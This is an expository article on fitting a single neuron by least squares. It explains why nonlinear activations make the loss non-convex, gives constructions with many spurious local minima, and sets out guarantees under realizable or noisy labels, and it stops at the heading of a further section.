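# Fitting a Single Neuron by Least Squares: Non-Convexity, Stochastic Gradient Descent and the Guarantees Available

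## What does it mean to fit a single neuron by least squares?

A single neuron is a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function σ to the sum. Fitting one by least squares means choosing the weights that minimize the average squared difference between its outputs and observed labels. If σ leaves the sum unchanged, this is linear regression. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the least-squares method in 1805 for working out the orbits of comets. If σ is nonlinear, the neuron is what Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, call the simplest possible nonlinear neural network.

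Statisticians have long used the same function. They call it a generalized linear model when they know σ and a single-index model when they must estimate σ along with the weights. In imaging, it appears in phase retrieval, which reconstructs a signal from measurements that record only squared magnitudes, so σ is the squaring function. Larger neural networks consist of many such units, with the outputs of some used as inputs to others.

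### The unit and its activation

Write the input as x = (x₁, …, x_d) and the weights as w = (w₁, …, w_d). The weighted sum is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the unit's output is σ(w·x). The function σ is the activation. Take the weights w = (1, −2). The input (4, 1) gives the weighted sum 4 − 2 = 2, and the input (3, 2) gives 3 − 4 = −1. What the unit then outputs depends on σ:

| Activation | σ(z) | Output at z = 2 | Output at z = −1 | Slope σ′(z) |
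|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | z | 2 | −1 | 1 everywhere |
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | 2 | 0 | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.88 | 0.27 | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), at most ¼ |
| Quadratic | z² | 4 | 1 | 2z |

The sigmoid maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1 and flattens at both ends, which is called saturation. The ReLU is flat only for negative sums. The quadratic is the only one of the four that falls before it rises, and it is symmetric about 0, so the weights w and −w give the same output on every input.

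Many units also add a constant b, the bias, and output σ(w·x + b). Appending a 1 to every input turns b into one more weight, as in *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. But many theorems about nonlinear units don't cover this case, because they require inputs that spread out in every direction and the appended coordinate never varies. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) found that learning a ReLU with a bias is a significantly different and harder problem than learning one without. Part of the reason is that a ReLU with a bias can output zero on nearly every input. This happens when the threshold t is large in max(W·x − t, 0), the form used by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, and then only the rare examples with non-zero labels give much information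 about W. Most of the theory concerns units without a bias.

### The squared loss

Suppose there are n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The empirical loss of a weight vector is its average squared error on them:

L̂(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

With the ReLU, the weights (1, −2) and the labels 3 and 0 for the two inputs above, the errors are 2 − 3 = −1 and 0 − 0 = 0, so the loss is ¼. The factor ½ cancels the 2 that appears when the square is differentiated. Some authors leave it out, which doubles every loss but does not change where the minima are.

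The population loss is the same average taken over the whole distribution from which the examples come:

L(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − y)²]

A training method can compute L̂. What its user usually cares about is L.

For a fixed input x, the number c that minimises the expected value of (y − c)² is the mean of y given x, whatever the shape of the noise, provided its variance is finite. Least squares therefore pulls the neuron's output towards the average label at each input. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance at every input, the least-squares weights also make the observed labels most probable, a connection Gauss made in 1809 for the linear case.

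Least squares is sensitive to gross errors. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with twenty points on the line y = 2x, where a typing mistake has changed one label to 10,000. The mistake raises the least-squares slope through the origin from 2.00 to 22.88. Minimising the absolute error on the same data still gives 2.00.

### Convexity and stationary points

For a unit with one weight, the loss is a curve, with the weight on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. With d weights, the loss is a surface over a d-dimensional space, and restricting it to any straight line in that space gives one such curve. The gradient is the vector of slopes in the coordinate directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature along any line. A stationary point is a weight vector at which the gradient is zero, so the slope is zero in every direction.

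A point where the slope is zero can be a minimum, a maximum, a shelf or a saddle. At 0, the curve w² has a minimum and −w² has a maximum. The curve w³ has a shelf there, with lower values to the left and higher values to the right. With two weights a and b, the surface a² − b² has a saddle at the origin, which is a minimum along the a direction and a maximum along the b direction.

A minimum may also be only local. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, use the curve w³ − 3w. It has a minimum of height −2 at w = 1, lower than everything nearby, but the curve is lower to the left of w = −2 and falls without limit as w decreases. A squared loss cannot fall below zero, so the corresponding curve for a neuron has two valleys of unequal depth. The bottom of the deeper valley is the global minimum, and the bottom of the shallower one is a spurious local minimum.

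Convexity rules this out. A function f is convex if the straight chord between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph:

f(θa + (1 − θ)b) ≤ θf(a) + (1 − θ)f(b) for all a, b and all θ between 0 and 1

A function with second derivatives is convex exactly when it has no negative curvature at any point in any direction. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. If a were a local minimum and some distant b had a lower value, the chord from a to b would slope downwards. The graph lies on or below the chord, so some points arbitrarily close to a would have lower values than a, which contradicts a being a local minimum. By a similar argument, every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, so a descent method that reaches a point where the gradient is zero has minimized the function.

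Without convexity, a point with zero gradient need not be a global minimum. Optimization notes from Stanford give two standard tests for a local minimum. At any local minimum, the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. A point with zero gradient and strictly positive curvature in every direction is a local minimum. Both tests depend only on the function near the point, so neither can rule out a lower minimum elsewhere.

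### The identity activation: linear least squares

With σ(z) = z the loss is convex whatever the data. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. Then

- the loss is (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖²,
- its gradient is (1/n)Xᵀ(Xw − y),
- its Hessian is (1/n)XᵀX.

The curvature in a direction u is (1/n)uᵀXᵀXu = (1/n)‖Xu‖², which is never negative, so the loss is convex. The Hessian does not depend on the labels, so even very wrong labels keep the loss convex and only shift its lowest point.

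Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXw = Xᵀy, which are linear in w. If the columns of X are linearly independent, which requires at least as many examples as weights, the solution is unique: w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. For example, we can fit a line with intercept b and slope s to the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 1 and 0. The normal equations are 3b + 3s = 2 and 3b + 5s = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2s = −1, so s = −1/2 and b = 7/6. The errors are 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6. This line has the smallest possible sum of squared errors on these three points, and finding it required no iterative search.

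If the columns are linearly dependent, for example because two are identical, the bowl becomes a trough with a level floor. Infinitely many weight vectors then attain the smallest loss, and none of them is a spurious minimum.

Put a nonlinear σ back and the gradient becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

The unknown w now appears inside σ and σ′, so setting this expression to zero no longer gives a linear system, and in general no formula solves it. In practice, people use stochastic gradient descent to search for good weights in small downhill steps. The Hessian now depends on the labels and on w, and the curvature may be negative.

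### Realizable, noisy and agnostic labels

How much anyone can prove about the search depends heavily on where the labels come from. The literature works with three assumptions.

In the realizable setting, every label is exactly y = σ(v·x) for some target weight vector v, so v attains the smallest possible loss, which is zero.

In the noisy setting y = σ(v·x) + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero at every input. Expanding the square in the population loss produces a cross term between ξ and the unit's error, and this term averages to zero. What remains is an identity that Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, use:

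L(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²] + L(v)

No weights have a lower population loss than v, and L(v) is half the variance of the noise. A method that reaches a loss within a small ε of L(v) has therefore found a unit whose outputs nearly match the true unit's.

In the agnostic setting the labels are arbitrary. There may be no v, and the natural yardstick is the best unit available:

OPT = the minimum of L(w) over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ W

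The bound W on the length of the weights is needed because without it the loss may have no minimizer. For example, if a sigmoid unit with one weight has to output 1 on positive inputs and 0 on negative ones, its loss keeps shrinking as the weight grows, so no finite weight minimizes it.

No single unit with an increasing activation can fit the parity function on two bits, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The unit would need larger weighted sums, including the bias b, on (1, 0) and (0, 1) than on (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because the sums for each pair of inputs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point about single ReLU units and parities in general. A quadratic unit with weights (1, −1) fits the two-bit parity function perfectly, so whether data are realizable depends on the activation as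 much as on the labels.

In the agnostic setting, the cross term no longer vanishes, so Frei and colleagues have only an inequality in place of the identity above. L(w) is at most twice the term that compares w with the best unit, plus twice OPT. Constants of this kind are common in agnostic results. For example, Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation*, look for a method whose output has loss at most C·OPT + ε for some constant C. The size of C does not matter on realizable data, where OPT is zero, but it matters a good deal on very noisy data, because with C = 2 the fitted unit may differ from the true one by as much as the noise.

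### Training loss, prediction and recovery

A theorem that a method "learns" a neuron can mean any of three different things: the method reaches a low training loss, the trained neuron predicts well on new data, or its weights come close to v.

A neuron can have a low training loss and still make useless predictions. Suppose a sigmoid unit has at least as many weights as there are examples, and the inputs are linearly independent. Then for any labels strictly between 0 and 1, even pure noise, the linear equations w·xᵢ = σ⁻¹(yᵢ) have a solution, and the training loss there is zero. The gap between the error on training labels and the error on fresh labels narrows with more examples. Abu-Mostafa, in lecture slides at Caltech, gives its size for linear regression with d inputs, an intercept and noise of variance s². The expected squared error is s²(1 − (d + 1)/n) on the training labels and s²(1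 + (d + 1)/n) on fresh labels at the same inputs. With nine inputs, these errors are 0.5s² and 1.5s² for 20 examples, and 0.99s² and 1.01s² for 1,000. Linear regression always reaches the global minimum of its training loss, so the gap is not caused by a failure to find that minimum.

A fitted neuron can predict well without recovering the true weights. If an input column is duplicated, a linear unit can split the weight between the two copies in any proportion without changing its predictions. A quadratic unit gives the same output for weights v and −v. Saturation has a similar effect. If the only inputs are 1 and −1 and the true weight of a sigmoid unit is 20, a fitted weight of 10 gives a population loss of about one billionth, even though it is half the true value.

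Conversely, for the usual activations, weights close to v predict almost as well as v on inputs of moderate length. The slope of a ReLU, for example, never exceeds 1, so the outputs of ReLU units with weights w and v on an input x differ by at most ‖w − v‖·‖x‖. Recovery is the strongest of the three results, but it makes sense only when there is a v to recover. For agnostic labels, one can ask at most for a loss close to OPT, and two quite different weight vectors may both attain it.

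## Why does a nonlinear activation make the problem non-convex?

The non-convexity comes from the nonlinear activation, not from the square in the loss. As a function of the prediction p, the loss ½(p − y)² has second derivative 1 everywhere, so it is strictly convex. *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2020) starts some of its proofs from this fact. For a linear unit, the loss is also convex in w, because the prediction w·x is linear in w. eCampusOntario's *Convex Functions* states that composing a convex function with an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) preserves convexity. A nonlinear σ bends the prediction as w moves along a straight line, and this bend can outweigh the upward curve of the square.

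### The second derivative for one example

Take a single example (x, y), write z = w·x, and let ℓ(z) = ½(σ(z) − y)². The chain rule gives ℓ′(z) = (σ(z) − y)σ′(z). Differentiating this product once more gives

ℓ″(z) = σ′(z)² + (σ(z) − y)σ″(z)

The slope term σ′(z)² is never negative. It is the curvature the loss would have if we replaced σ with its tangent line at z. The residual term (σ(z) − y)σ″(z) is the unit's error times the second derivative of σ, and it can have either sign. It is negative if the output is too high where σ curves downwards, or too low where σ curves upwards. The loss has negative curvature wherever the residual term is negative and larger in size than the slope term.

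With d weights, moving w in a direction u changes z at the rate u·x, so the curvature of the loss in that direction is ℓ″(w·x)(u·x)². Averaging over n examples gives the Hessian of the empirical loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ σ′(w·xᵢ)² xᵢxᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

For the identity activation, σ′ is 1 and σ″ is 0, so the formula reduces to (1/n)XᵀX, the matrix of linear least squares. In general, the sum of slope terms is the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls the sum of residual terms the "non-convex contribution". Each input enters the formula twice, so an input ten times as long contributes a hundred times the curvature for the same z and y.

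Larger networks have the same split. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) derive the curvature in each weight of a deep network as a squared gradient plus the residual times a sum that is linear in the activations' second derivatives. They expect σ″ to matter a good deal in the early and middle stages of adversarial training, when residuals are typically still large.

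In the realizable setting, the target weights v fit every label exactly. All residuals are zero at v, so the Hessian there equals its Gauss–Newton part, as *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) points out, and the loss has no negative curvature. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) splits the population Hessian in the same way, with σ(w·x) − σ(v·x) as the residual. Zero-mean label noise averages out, so the population loss has no negative curvature at v with noisy labels either. Away from v, the residual term can have either sign even without noise, as *AGGLIO* (2021) observes for the sigmoid.

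### Only affine activations are convex for every label

Suppose σ is twice differentiable but not affine. Then σ″(z₀) is non-zero at some point z₀. Choose the label

y = σ(z₀) + (σ′(z₀)² + 1)/σ″(z₀)

The residual at z₀ is then −(σ′(z₀)² + 1)/σ″(z₀). Its product with σ″(z₀) is −σ′(z₀)² − 1, so ℓ″(z₀) = −1 and the loss is not convex for this label. Conversely, if σ is affine, σ″ is zero and ℓ″ = σ′² is never negative. Affine activations are therefore the only twice-differentiable ones whose squared loss is convex for every real label.

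The ReLU has no second derivative at 0, but a limiting argument works without one. Suppose the loss ½σ² − yσ + ½y² is convex for every label y. Dropping the constant ½y² and dividing by a positive y leaves σ²/(2y) − σ, which is also convex, and so is its limit as y grows, −σ. The same argument with large negative labels shows that σ is convex. Only an affine σ allows both σ and −σ to be convex, and the ReLU is not affine, so its loss is non-convex for some label.

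This theorem promises only that some label makes the loss non-convex, and that label may be an absurd one. For the sigmoid at z₀ = 1, the recipe gives y ≈ −10.7, although the unit's outputs lie between 0 and 1. Whether the loss is convex for the labels in an actual data set is a separate question, and for some labels it is. If σ is convex and never falls below y, then σ − y is convex and non-negative, and its square is convex as well. Two activations meet this condition whenever y ≤ 0:

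- For the exponential, σ(z) = e^z, the second derivative is e^z(2e^z − y), which is positive.
- For the ReLU, the loss is constant at ½y² for negative z and then rises along the parabola ½(z − y)².

These exceptions are of little practical use. If no label is positive, the weights w = 0 already minimise the loss of a ReLU unit. An exponential unit can only fit such labels by pushing its outputs towards zero, and for a single example with a non-zero input, no finite weights attain the lowest possible loss. If a label y is positive, the exponential unit's loss on that example has negative curvature for every z below ln(y/2).

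### The sigmoid, the ReLU and the square

The sigmoid's second derivative is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which lies between −0.096 and 0.096, as *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) calculates. Its slope σ(1 − σ) is at most ¼, so the slope term never exceeds 1/16, or 0.0625, while the residual term can be larger than that when the error is close to 1. For the label y = 0,

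ℓ″ = σ²(1 − σ)² + σ²(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ) = σ²(1 − σ)(2 − 3σ)

This is negative once the output exceeds 2/3, which happens when z exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. By symmetry, the loss for y = 1 has negative curvature when the output is below 1/3. If the data include both labels, every example's loss is guaranteed to curve upwards only while the outputs stay between 1/3 and 2/3. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) provides a general convexity test for losses on binary labels, and applying it to the squared loss with a sigmoid gives the same interval. A sigmoid unit restricted to that interval would have a convex loss but could not make confident predictions.

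The ReLU has σ″ = 0 on both sides of zero, so the formula for ℓ″ gives 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. For y > 0, the non-convexity comes entirely from the kink at z = 0. The loss is constant at ½y² up to the kink and then starts to fall with slope −y, whereas the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. With y = 1, for example, the loss is ½ at z = −1 and 0 at z = 1. The chord between these points has height ¼ at z = 0, where the loss is ½.

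With several weights, each example with a positive label puts a kink of this kind along the set where w·xᵢ = 0. Between these boundaries the loss is a convex quadratic. Two examples are enough to create two separate local minima. For a ReLU unit with one weight and the examples (x, y) = (1, 1) and (−1, 2), a positive weight can fit only the first example and a negative weight only the second. The summed squared error is 4 at w = 1, rises to 5 at w = 0 and falls to 1 at w = −2, so w = 1 is a spurious local minimum.

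For the square activation, the loss ½(z² − y)² has second derivative 6z² − 2y. With y = 1, it has minima at z = −1 and z = 1, a local maximum between them, and negative curvature for |z| below about 0.58. For a whole data set, non-convexity follows from symmetry. The weights w and −w give the same outputs, so if w minimises the loss, −w does too. A convex loss would then take its minimum value everywhere on the segment between them, including the origin, where the unit outputs zero on every input. The loss is therefore non-convex whenever some weights fit the data better than a constant output of zero. The minima at w and −w are equally low, so this kind of non-convexity does not by itself create a spurious minimum.

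### Bounded activations and saturation

A more general argument applies to bounded activations. A convex function defined on the whole space cannot have an upper bound unless it is constant. As eCampusOntario explains, the graph of a differentiable convex function never goes below any of its tangents. If the function is not constant, it has a sloping tangent, which rises without limit in one direction. The function lies on or above that tangent, so it also rises without limit.

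If the labels lie between 0 and 1, as a sigmoid unit's outputs do, neither the loss on any example nor the average loss exceeds ½. A convex function of w that is bounded above everywhere must be constant, so the squared loss of a sigmoid unit is non-convex on every data set where it depends on w at all, including realizable data without noise. The same holds for tanh and every other bounded activation with finite labels. The argument does not apply to the ReLU or the square, whose losses can grow without limit.

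A loss with an upper bound must level off as it rises. The next table shows this for a sigmoid unit with the label y = 0 as its weighted sum moves away from the right answer.

| z | Output σ(z) | Loss ½σ² | Slope ℓ′(z) | Curvature ℓ″(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.388 | 0.092 | −0.059 |
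| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 0.0066 | −0.0065 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.49995 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |

The slope is steepest at z = ln 2, where the curvature changes sign, and shrinks as z grows beyond that. At z = 10 the unit's error is close to its maximum, yet the slope is about 3,000 times smaller than at ln 2, an effect called saturation. With x = 1 and a step size of 1, gradient descent from z = 10 needs about 22,000 steps to bring z to 0. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth describe this as a second difficulty with combining the sigmoid and the squared loss, separate from local minima. It arises even with one example, where there is no spurious minimum. They also show that a different loss, matched to the activation, is convex and is flat only at its minimum.

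As the output approaches 1, σ′ and σ″ shrink at the same rate. The slope term in ℓ″ is the square of σ′, so it shrinks much faster than the residual term, which is σ″ times a residual that stays close to 1. The negative residual term therefore outweighs the slope term, which gives the flat region negative curvature. At z = 5, the slope term is only 0.00004 and the residual term is −0.0065. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Adaptive Prediction and Control for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found the same pattern in a related model, where an instrument clips a noisy signal to a fixed range and the prediction is the average clipped reading. The Hessian of their squared loss has the same two terms, and the loss has negative curvature whenever the weighted sum is far enough below zero.

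The ReLU has a more extreme flat region because its gradient is exactly zero for negative z. An example with w·x < 0 therefore contributes nothing to a gradient step, however large its error. If the dataset is a single example x with a positive label, every weight vector w with w·x < 0 is technically a spurious local minimum.

### Two examples with a sigmoid

For the sigmoid, a spurious minimum requires at least two examples. The slope of the loss on one example is (σ(z) − y)σ′(z). Since σ′ is always positive, the slope has the same sign as the residual σ(z) − y, which changes sign at most once as z increases. The loss on one example therefore has at most one valley. A function with at most one valley along every line is called quasi-convex. *Composite Binary Losses* proves this property for a broad class of losses on two-valued labels, and notes that a sum of quasi-convex functions need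 not be quasi-convex.

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Beyond Convexity*, give an example with two weights and no noise. The inputs are (0, −ln 4) and (−ln 4, 0), both with label 1/5, and the weights (1, 1) fit them exactly. The average squared error is 0.0170 at (3, 1) and at (1, 3), but 0.0199 at the midpoint (2, 2). A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the error is not convex. The example still has no spurious minimum, because some weights fit the labels exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that with an increasing activation, the error never falls as the weights move in a straight line away from a perfect fit.

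If no weight fits both examples, the sum can have two valleys. Auer and colleagues plot the error of a sigmoid unit with one weight on the examples (x, y) = (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25):

E(w) = (σ(10w) − 0.55)² + (σ(0.7w) − 0.25)²

Fitting the example at x = 10 exactly requires w = 0.020, and fitting the one at x = 0.7 exactly requires w = −1.569. The values below show the error at a range of weights.

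| w | Output at x = 10 (label 0.55) | Output at x = 0.7 (label 0.25) | Summed squared error E(w) | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.3396 | |
| −1.57 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.3025 | spurious minimum |
| −1 | 0.000 | 0.332 | 0.3091 | |
| −0.53 | 0.005 | 0.408 | 0.3221 | top of the barrier |
| −0.3 | 0.047 | 0.448 | 0.2917 | |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0650 | |
| 0.013 | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.0640 | global minimum |
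| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.517 | 0.1043 | |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.3773 | |

Dividing these errors by four gives the empirical loss L̂. At the spurious minimum, the unit fits the example at x = 0.7 almost perfectly but outputs nearly zero at x = 10, where the label is 0.55. The error there is 4.7 times the lowest possible error. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −1 ends at the spurious minimum, because the error would have to rise from 0.3091 to 0.3221 on the way to the global minimum.

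The extra valley arises because the activation saturates. In the example at x = 10, the input multiplies every change in w by ten, so the error has a narrow valley around w = 0.02 and is almost flat for w below about −0.5. In that flat region, this example adds a nearly constant 0.3025 to the total error, which does not remove the much wider valley that the example at x = 0.7 has around w = −1.57. The barrier between the two valleys is where the narrow one begins. At w = −0.53, with the errors halved as in ℓ, the example at x = 10 contributes about −0.26 to the curvature and the one at x = 0.7 only +0.03.

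The spurious minimum depends on the large difference in scale between the two inputs. If the input 10 becomes 1 and the labels stay the same, still no value of w fits the data exactly, but the two valleys merge into one, with its lowest point near w = −0.34. Conflicting labels and a non-convex loss are therefore not enough to produce a spurious minimum.

Auer and colleagues then add more examples, chosen to place new valleys in the flat regions of the existing error. With such data, the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, prove that the same non-convex loss for sigmoid units has a single local minimum under more favorable assumptions about the data. They assume that a true unit generates the 0/1 labels at random and that there are enough examples, with inputs spread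 in every direction. The result holds with high probability and covers only weights within a bounded ball.

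## How many bad local minima can there be, and how many are there typically?

The squared loss of a sigmoid unit can have exponentially many local minima on contrived data, but it typically has just one when there are enough random examples labelled by a true sigmoid unit. For activations that both fall and rise, such as the square, bad local minima can exist even when some weights fit every label. Recent work estimates how many examples it takes to remove them.

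### Early counterexamples

Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Back propagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, constructed 125 training examples with binary inputs for which the summed squared error of a sigmoid unit with four weights and a bias has a local minimum that is not global. Four binary inputs allow only 16 combinations, so many of the examples have the same inputs. Sontag and Sussmann did not know whether a substantially smaller binary data set could also produce such a minimum. With real-valued inputs, the two examples at x = 10 and x = 0.7 are enough.

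Least squares can also misclassify linearly separable points when there is no spurious minimum. In *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989) constructed two linearly separable groups of points for which the only minimum of the squared error misclassifies some points. The perceptron, an older learning rule that changes the weights only after a misclassification, always finds a separating boundary for such data. Brady and colleagues also found four two-dimensional vectors for which a unit has local minima with a large basin, so many starting points lead to them.

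The weights with the lowest error can fail to separate the data, even when other weights would. In a small example, a sigmoid unit with one weight and a bias is fitted to one example at x = 0 with target 0.1, and to two examples at x = 1 and a hundred at x = 100, all with target 0.9. A unit steep enough to output about 0.1 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1 outputs almost exactly 1 at x = 100. It overshoots a hundred targets by 0.1 each, for a summed squared error of 1.0. The lowest error is about 0.42, at w ≈ 0.017 and b ≈ 0.54, where the unit outputs 0.63 at x = 0, on the wrong side of ½. All weights that separate the groups have an error above 0.45.

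The problem arises because the loss penalises outputs that are too far on the correct side. It would not arise with targets of 0 and 1, because adding a positive multiple of a separating weight vector to any weights would move every output closer to its target, so the loss would have no stationary point. Sontag and Sussmann (1991), in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*, kept targets inside the range but did not penalise outputs beyond the targets. Gradient descent on that loss separates any separable data. If the data are not separable, a sigmoid unit can still have bad local minima.

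### A construction with exponentially many minima

Auer and colleagues base their proof on minimum-containing sets. A minimum-containing set is an open, bounded set U such that for every point on its boundary, some point inside U has a lower error. A continuous error function has a minimum over U and its boundary, and that minimum cannot be on the boundary, so U contains a local minimum. Disjoint minimum-containing sets therefore contain different local minima.

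The construction starts with one weight and adds valleys one at a time. Choose a positive weight w\* and give every example the same label, y = σ(w\*). An example with input x then has zero error at w = w\*/x, so examples with different inputs call for different weights. Suppose the examples so far have produced n valleys, all at positive weights. Add an example with a very large input X. Two things need checking:

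- **The new valley survives.** The new example has its own valley around w\*/X, very close to zero. The old error is continuous, so it is nearly constant across such a narrow interval and cannot fill the valley in.
- **The old valleys survive.** At the old valleys, Xw is so large that the unit's output on the new example is almost exactly 1. The new example therefore adds nearly the same amount, (1 − y)², everywhere in that region, which leaves the shape of the old valleys intact.

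There are now n + 1 local minima, and repeating the step gives one per example. The table shows the squared errors for three examples with inputs 1, 100 and 10,000, all labelled 0.75.

| w | Error at x = 1 | Error at x = 100 | Error at x = 10,000 | Sum | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | |
| 0.00011 | 0.0625 | 0.0611 | 0.0000 | 0.1236 | minimum |
| 0.0006 | 0.0624 | 0.0552 | 0.0613 | 0.1789 | barrier |
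| 0.011 | 0.0611 | 0.0000 | 0.0625 | 0.1236 | minimum |
| 0.06 | 0.0552 | 0.0613 | 0.0625 | 0.1790 | barrier |
| 1.1 | 0.0000 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | minimum |
| 10 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | |

At each minimum the unit fits one example and misses the other two.

To get exponential growth, spread the examples over d coordinates. Take k one-dimensional examples that produce k valleys, and place a copy of them on each coordinate axis, so that every input has only one non-zero entry. An example on axis j depends only on the weight w_j, and the total error splits into a sum:

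E(w) = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_d)

The one-dimensional error f has k valleys. Choosing one valley interval for each of the d coordinates gives a box with these intervals as sides. At any point on the boundary of the box, at least one coordinate is at an end of its interval. Moving every such coordinate to a point inside its interval where f is lower, while keeping the others fixed, gives a point inside the box with a lower total error. The box is therefore a minimum-containing set. Each coordinate has k possible intervals, so there are k^d disjoint boxes and at least k^d local minima.

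With n examples, k can be as large as ⌊n/d⌋, which gives ⌊n/d⌋^d minima. Ten examples in two dimensions give 5² = 25 minima, and Auer and colleagues plot such a surface. A hundred examples in 20 dimensions give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. The argument works for any loss and non-constant activation whose combination is continuous and bounded. For a unit with a bias, the count is ⌊n/(2d)⌋^d if the activation and loss are suitably symmetric, as the sigmoid and squared loss are.

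We cannot judge how bad the minima are from their number alone. In the table they are almost equally high, so a descent method would lose little by ending in the wrong one. Changing the common label from 0.75 to 0.6 gives minima with heights of about 0.02, 0.17 and 0.32, so the highest is about sixteen times the lowest. The inputs in the construction differ enormously in scale, although Auer and colleagues note that in practice minima appear with inputs of moderate size.

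### Labels that some weights fit exactly

None of these data sets is realizable. For realizable data and an increasing activation, Auer and colleagues showed that the error never falls along a straight line away from a perfect fit v. The proof is short. As the weights move from v to v + ar, with a growing from zero, the weighted sum on example i changes by a(r·xᵢ), which keeps the same sign and never shrinks in size. Because σ is increasing, the output moves away from the label σ(v·xᵢ) or stays where it is. No example's error falls, so the total error doesn't fall either.

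In the other direction, from any w towards v, the error never rises. If σ has a positive slope everywhere, as the sigmoid does, it strictly falls. The gradient of the empirical loss makes this precise:

∇L̂(w)·(w − v) = (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(v·xᵢ)) σ′(w·xᵢ) (w·xᵢ − v·xᵢ)

The first and last factors in each term have the same sign, so no term is negative. The sum is zero only if w fits every example. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, so the loss has no bad local minima or saddles.

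For a ReLU, the slope σ′ can be zero, so the loss can have plateaus away from v. For a sigmoid, the slope is never zero but can be tiny. The inequality guarantees that the direction towards v is downhill but puts no lower limit on how steep it is, so gradient descent may barely move in a saturated region. The argument holds only if every label fits, so one wrong label invalidates it. It also fails for the square activation, because the error rises away from v but must return to zero at −v.

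Auer and colleagues left open whether the number of minima grows exponentially on any natural data.

### Random inputs and a true unit

The single-minimum theorem of Mei and colleagues was the first general positive result for noisy labels. Each label is 1 with probability σ(v·x) and 0 otherwise, so no weights fit the data exactly. The precise conditions on the rest are:

- The activation has a positive slope everywhere, and its first three derivatives are bounded.
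- The inputs have mean zero, vary in every direction, and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The search stays within a ball of radius r around the origin, and v has length at most r/3.

Under these conditions there is a constant C such that with n ≥ C d log d examples, the empirical loss has exactly one local minimum in the ball, with high probability.

The proof starts with the population loss. Label noise averages out, leaving a mean label of σ(v·x) at x, so the inequality for realizable labels holds with an expectation in place of the sum, and v is the only stationary point. Mei and colleagues then show that the empirical gradient is uniformly close to the population gradient throughout the ball, with an error of order √(d log n / n). The Hessians are equally close, up to constants. Far from v, the population gradient is too large for this error to cancel, so the empirical loss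 has no stationary point there. Near v, the population loss curves upwards in every direction. Because the Hessians are close, the empirical loss does too, so it can have only one minimum there.

Gradient descent with a small fixed step finds this minimum from any start within 2r/3 of v, including w = 0. Each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a constant factor that does not depend on n or d. The minimum lies within a constant times √(d log n / n) of v. The required number of examples is nearly the smallest possible, because no method can estimate v from fewer than d binary labels. If only s of the weights in v are non-zero, adding a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values reduces the requirement to about s log² d examples.

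The constant C depends on r, the activation and the input distribution, and Mei and colleagues do not compute it. It could be large for a sigmoid unit with long weight vectors, because saturation shrinks the gradient that the argument relies on. The theorem covers only increasing activations.

### Counting stationary points

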